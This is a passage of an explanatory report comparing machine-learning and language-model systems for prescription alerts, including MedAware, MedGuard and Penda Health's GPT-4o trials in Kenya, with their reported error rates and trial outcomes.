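The best training label for a dose or interaction alert is probably a reviewer's judgment, based on the patient's record, of whether the alert mattered. Reviewers would have to judge accepted alerts as well as overrides, and some orders that set off no alert. This is expensive, but *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a review, lists a model trained on only 3,047 expert-labeled examples that found 80 percent of the cases it was looking for. Based on the model's other published scores, about 64 percent of its flags were correct.

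Pharmacists' interventions are easier to collect as training labels because hospitals already record them. According to *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a system by Corny and colleagues that combined rules with machine learning caught 74 percent of the orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention, and 74 percent of the orders it flagged did need one. Unlike an override, an intervention shows that somebody thought the order was worth changing. However, a model trained on interventions would also learn to miss the problems that pharmacists miss.

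With either label, the hospital could keep showing a random 5 percent of the alerts that the model would hide. Reviewers could then check how many of those alerts warned of real dangers and whether prescribers heeded them.

### Orders that are unusual for the patient

A third method starts from past records instead of existing alerts. The software described in *Better medicine through machine learning* estimates how likely an order is for a particular kind of patient, and flags the order if the probability is very low. Suppose 10,000 similar patients have received a drug, and only three got a dose as high as the one being ordered. The estimated probability is 0.0003, so if the cutoff is 0.001, the software shows an alert, even if nobody wrote a rule for that drug.

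The result depends on which patients count as similar. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* criticizes one such method for using only the dose and daily frequency, not the patient's age or weight. A 1,000-milligram dose of acetaminophen is normal for an adult, so that method might not flag it for a two-year-old weighing 12 kilograms.

This approach should work better for slips such as an extra zero than for interactions. If doctors in a hospital often prescribe warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the software could miss the combination because it is not unusual there, even though it is dangerous. A hospital would therefore still need rules for common mistakes. The software could also flag a correct treatment for a rare disease.

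The best-known commercial system is MedAware, from Israel. Its published studies give few details of how the model works. Segal and colleagues' *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events* (2019) reports a 16-month test on one hospital ward. The system produced 282 alerts, about four a week, for 78,017 prescriptions. The ward's staff judged 85 percent of the alerts valid and 80 percent useful. The study's abstract reports that 43 percent of all alerts led to changes in later orders, while *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* gives 135 changed or stopped prescriptions, or 48 percent of the alerts.

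| Evaluation | Alerts | Judged valid | Changed the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAware on an Israeli ward, in use | 0.4% of orders | 85% | 43% or 48% |
| MedAware on past outpatient records from two US centers | 10,668 | 79.7% of a sample | Prescribers never saw the alerts |
| MedGuard, in use | 2.28% of prescriptions | Not given | 56.55% accepted |

The second row comes from *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020), which also found that the centers' existing software would not have generated 68.2 percent of the alerts. In an earlier study by Gordon Schiff and colleagues, reviewers judged three-quarters of MedAware's alerts valid and three-quarters of those useful, so about 56 percent of all the alerts were both.

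The third row comes from *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*. MedGuard is a machine-learning system that checks whether a drug fits the patient's diagnoses. Prescribers could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which doesn't change treatment, so MedGuard's acceptance rate isn't comparable with the share of MedAware's alerts that changed an order.

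Sixty percent of MedAware's alerts on the Israeli ward came after staff had dispensed the drug, because something about the patient had changed, such as a vital sign. Prescribing systems check most interaction tables only when a drug is ordered, so these alerts may catch dangers that the tables miss. But the ward ran MedAware alongside its old alert system, so prescribers may have seen slightly more alerts in total. The study also doesn't show how many errors the software missed.

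*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* compares MedAware with the old rules at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts and "over 8 times as many prescribing changes". The second figure could be a total or a rate per alert. If it is a rate per alert, the old rules led to about 12 times as many changes overall, because they produced so many more alerts. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, but a hospital that switched off the old rules could also lose useful ones.

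### Language models that check prescriptions

Large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, can read free-text notes that ordinary rules don't use. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* describes a prototype called HELIOT, which combines written descriptions of past reactions with data on drugs and their ingredients. In a test on invented patient cases, it identified allergy risks more accurately than conventional rules. A test like this can't show whether a busy prescriber would respond to the warnings.

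#### In clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has tested a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with real patients. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The model checked their notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, so the figures below cover more than dose and interaction alerts.

In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024. In 62 percent of the records, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 records, and clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 of these. The reviewers found no resulting harm to patients, but clinicians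 who ignore most advice may not be choosing well which advice to ignore.

The second version runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record. It shows a green mark for no concern and a yellow bell, which the clinician can choose to open, for a moderate concern. A red warning is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but can then override. Penda set the boundaries between the colors by giving the model written examples. In early tests, the software showed too many red warnings about missing details of a patient's history, so Penda made the standard for those details more lenient.

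Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without this tool over 39,849 visits. The software also ran during the second group's visits but hid its warnings, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received. This design is useful for studying overrides because some problems disappear before the end of a visit even without a warning.

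At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with a serious problem still marked red. The warnings had made almost no difference, even though Penda's reviewers considered them generally good. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and showed each one how often they left warnings unresolved compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among those without it.

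Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid the problems in advance, and the share of their visits with a red result on the first check fell from 45 to 35 percent. So clinicians can pay much more attention to warnings even if most of the warnings remain, though the faster software and revised warnings probably helped too. The clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved improved at first but then got worse again.

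Physicians who reviewed the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool found 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Grading by two of its newer models showed a larger reduction, of 19 to 22 percent. Those models may have scored notes too favorably when clinicians had revised them in response to feedback from a related model, so the physicians' figure is safer to use.

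Physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where the final treatment check was red, and still found them in 34 percent of visits where it was green.

#### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and analyzed data from 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After they adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial does not show a benefit, though it cannot rule out a modest one.

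A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the 1,000, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The panel thought 716 of these decisions were unjustified. At least 289 of the unjustified decisions were to follow a warning only in part, because the other two groups total only 427.

Clinicians ignored 23 percent of these warnings outright, far below the usual override rate for interaction alerts. The panel still judged that they handled most of the warnings badly, and false alarms can't explain much of that. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but more than nine in ten warnings were already appropriate, which left little room to improve. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

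In the trial, overall use of antibiotics in patients with fever was similar in the two groups. Among patients who needed an antibiotic, Agweyu and colleagues found poor or unsafe prescriptions for 5 of 29 in the group with the tool and 14 of 48 in the other group. With so few patients, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing who sees the alert

Software can also choose which prescribers to warn. Researchers at UCLA tested an alert about antipsychotic drugs for people with dementia, who have a higher risk of death when taking these drugs. The alert concerned the choice of drug, not its dose or an interaction. According to CTSA's *Can digital alerts curb antipsychotic prescribing in dementia care*, a news article from a US research program, the trial randomized 146 providers and enrolled 139 patients over 19 months. If a provider prescribed the drug anyway, the software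 defaulted to a lower dose and a shorter course.

The alert did not significantly reduce prescribing overall, but it had a larger effect on providers who usually prescribed more of these drugs. Catherine Sarkisian, who led the study, suggested showing future alerts only to heavy prescribers to avoid interrupting everyone else.

That is a reasonable idea to test, but the evidence for it is weak. The trial averaged less than one patient per provider, so the result for heavy prescribers probably comes from a small number of people. Heavy prescribers also have more prescriptions to cut. The trial tested the warning together with the default, so some of them may simply have accepted the lower default dose.

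If the result holds up, it is another reason not to use override rates to choose which doctors see an alert. Doctors who often prescribe antipsychotics may also override the alert often, and a model trained on overrides would then hide it from the doctors whose prescribing it could change. A hospital could instead show an alert to doctors who don't routinely do what it recommends. In Rotterdam, for example, surgeons did not routinely measure potassium but internal medicine physicians did, so the potassium alert could go to the surgeons.

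Targeting alerts at particular prescribers is better suited to habits than to slips. A doctor who has never ordered a tenfold overdose can still type an extra zero, so every prescriber should get the overdose warning.

### Fewer alerts or fewer injuries?

| System | Strongest result | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Override prediction in Taiwan | Predicted physicians' responses | Not tested |
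| MedAware | Few alerts, most judged valid, and nearly half changed orders | No reduction in injuries reported |
| MedGuard | Few alerts, more than half accepted | No reduction in injuries reported |
| Penda's language model | 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference in treatment failure |
| UCLA's antipsychotic alert | Larger effect on heavy prescribers | No increase in hospital visits or deaths |

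Only Penda's trial was designed to detect a benefit to patients. There, 14 patients in the group with the tool died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. These events were too few to tell whether the groups differed. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

A trial of dose or interaction alerts could be smaller if it counted how many patients received a dangerous order, as the Dutch intensive care trial did. That number fell clearly in the Dutch trial, which used a list of interactions that experts had chosen. None of the machine-learning systems has yet matched that result.
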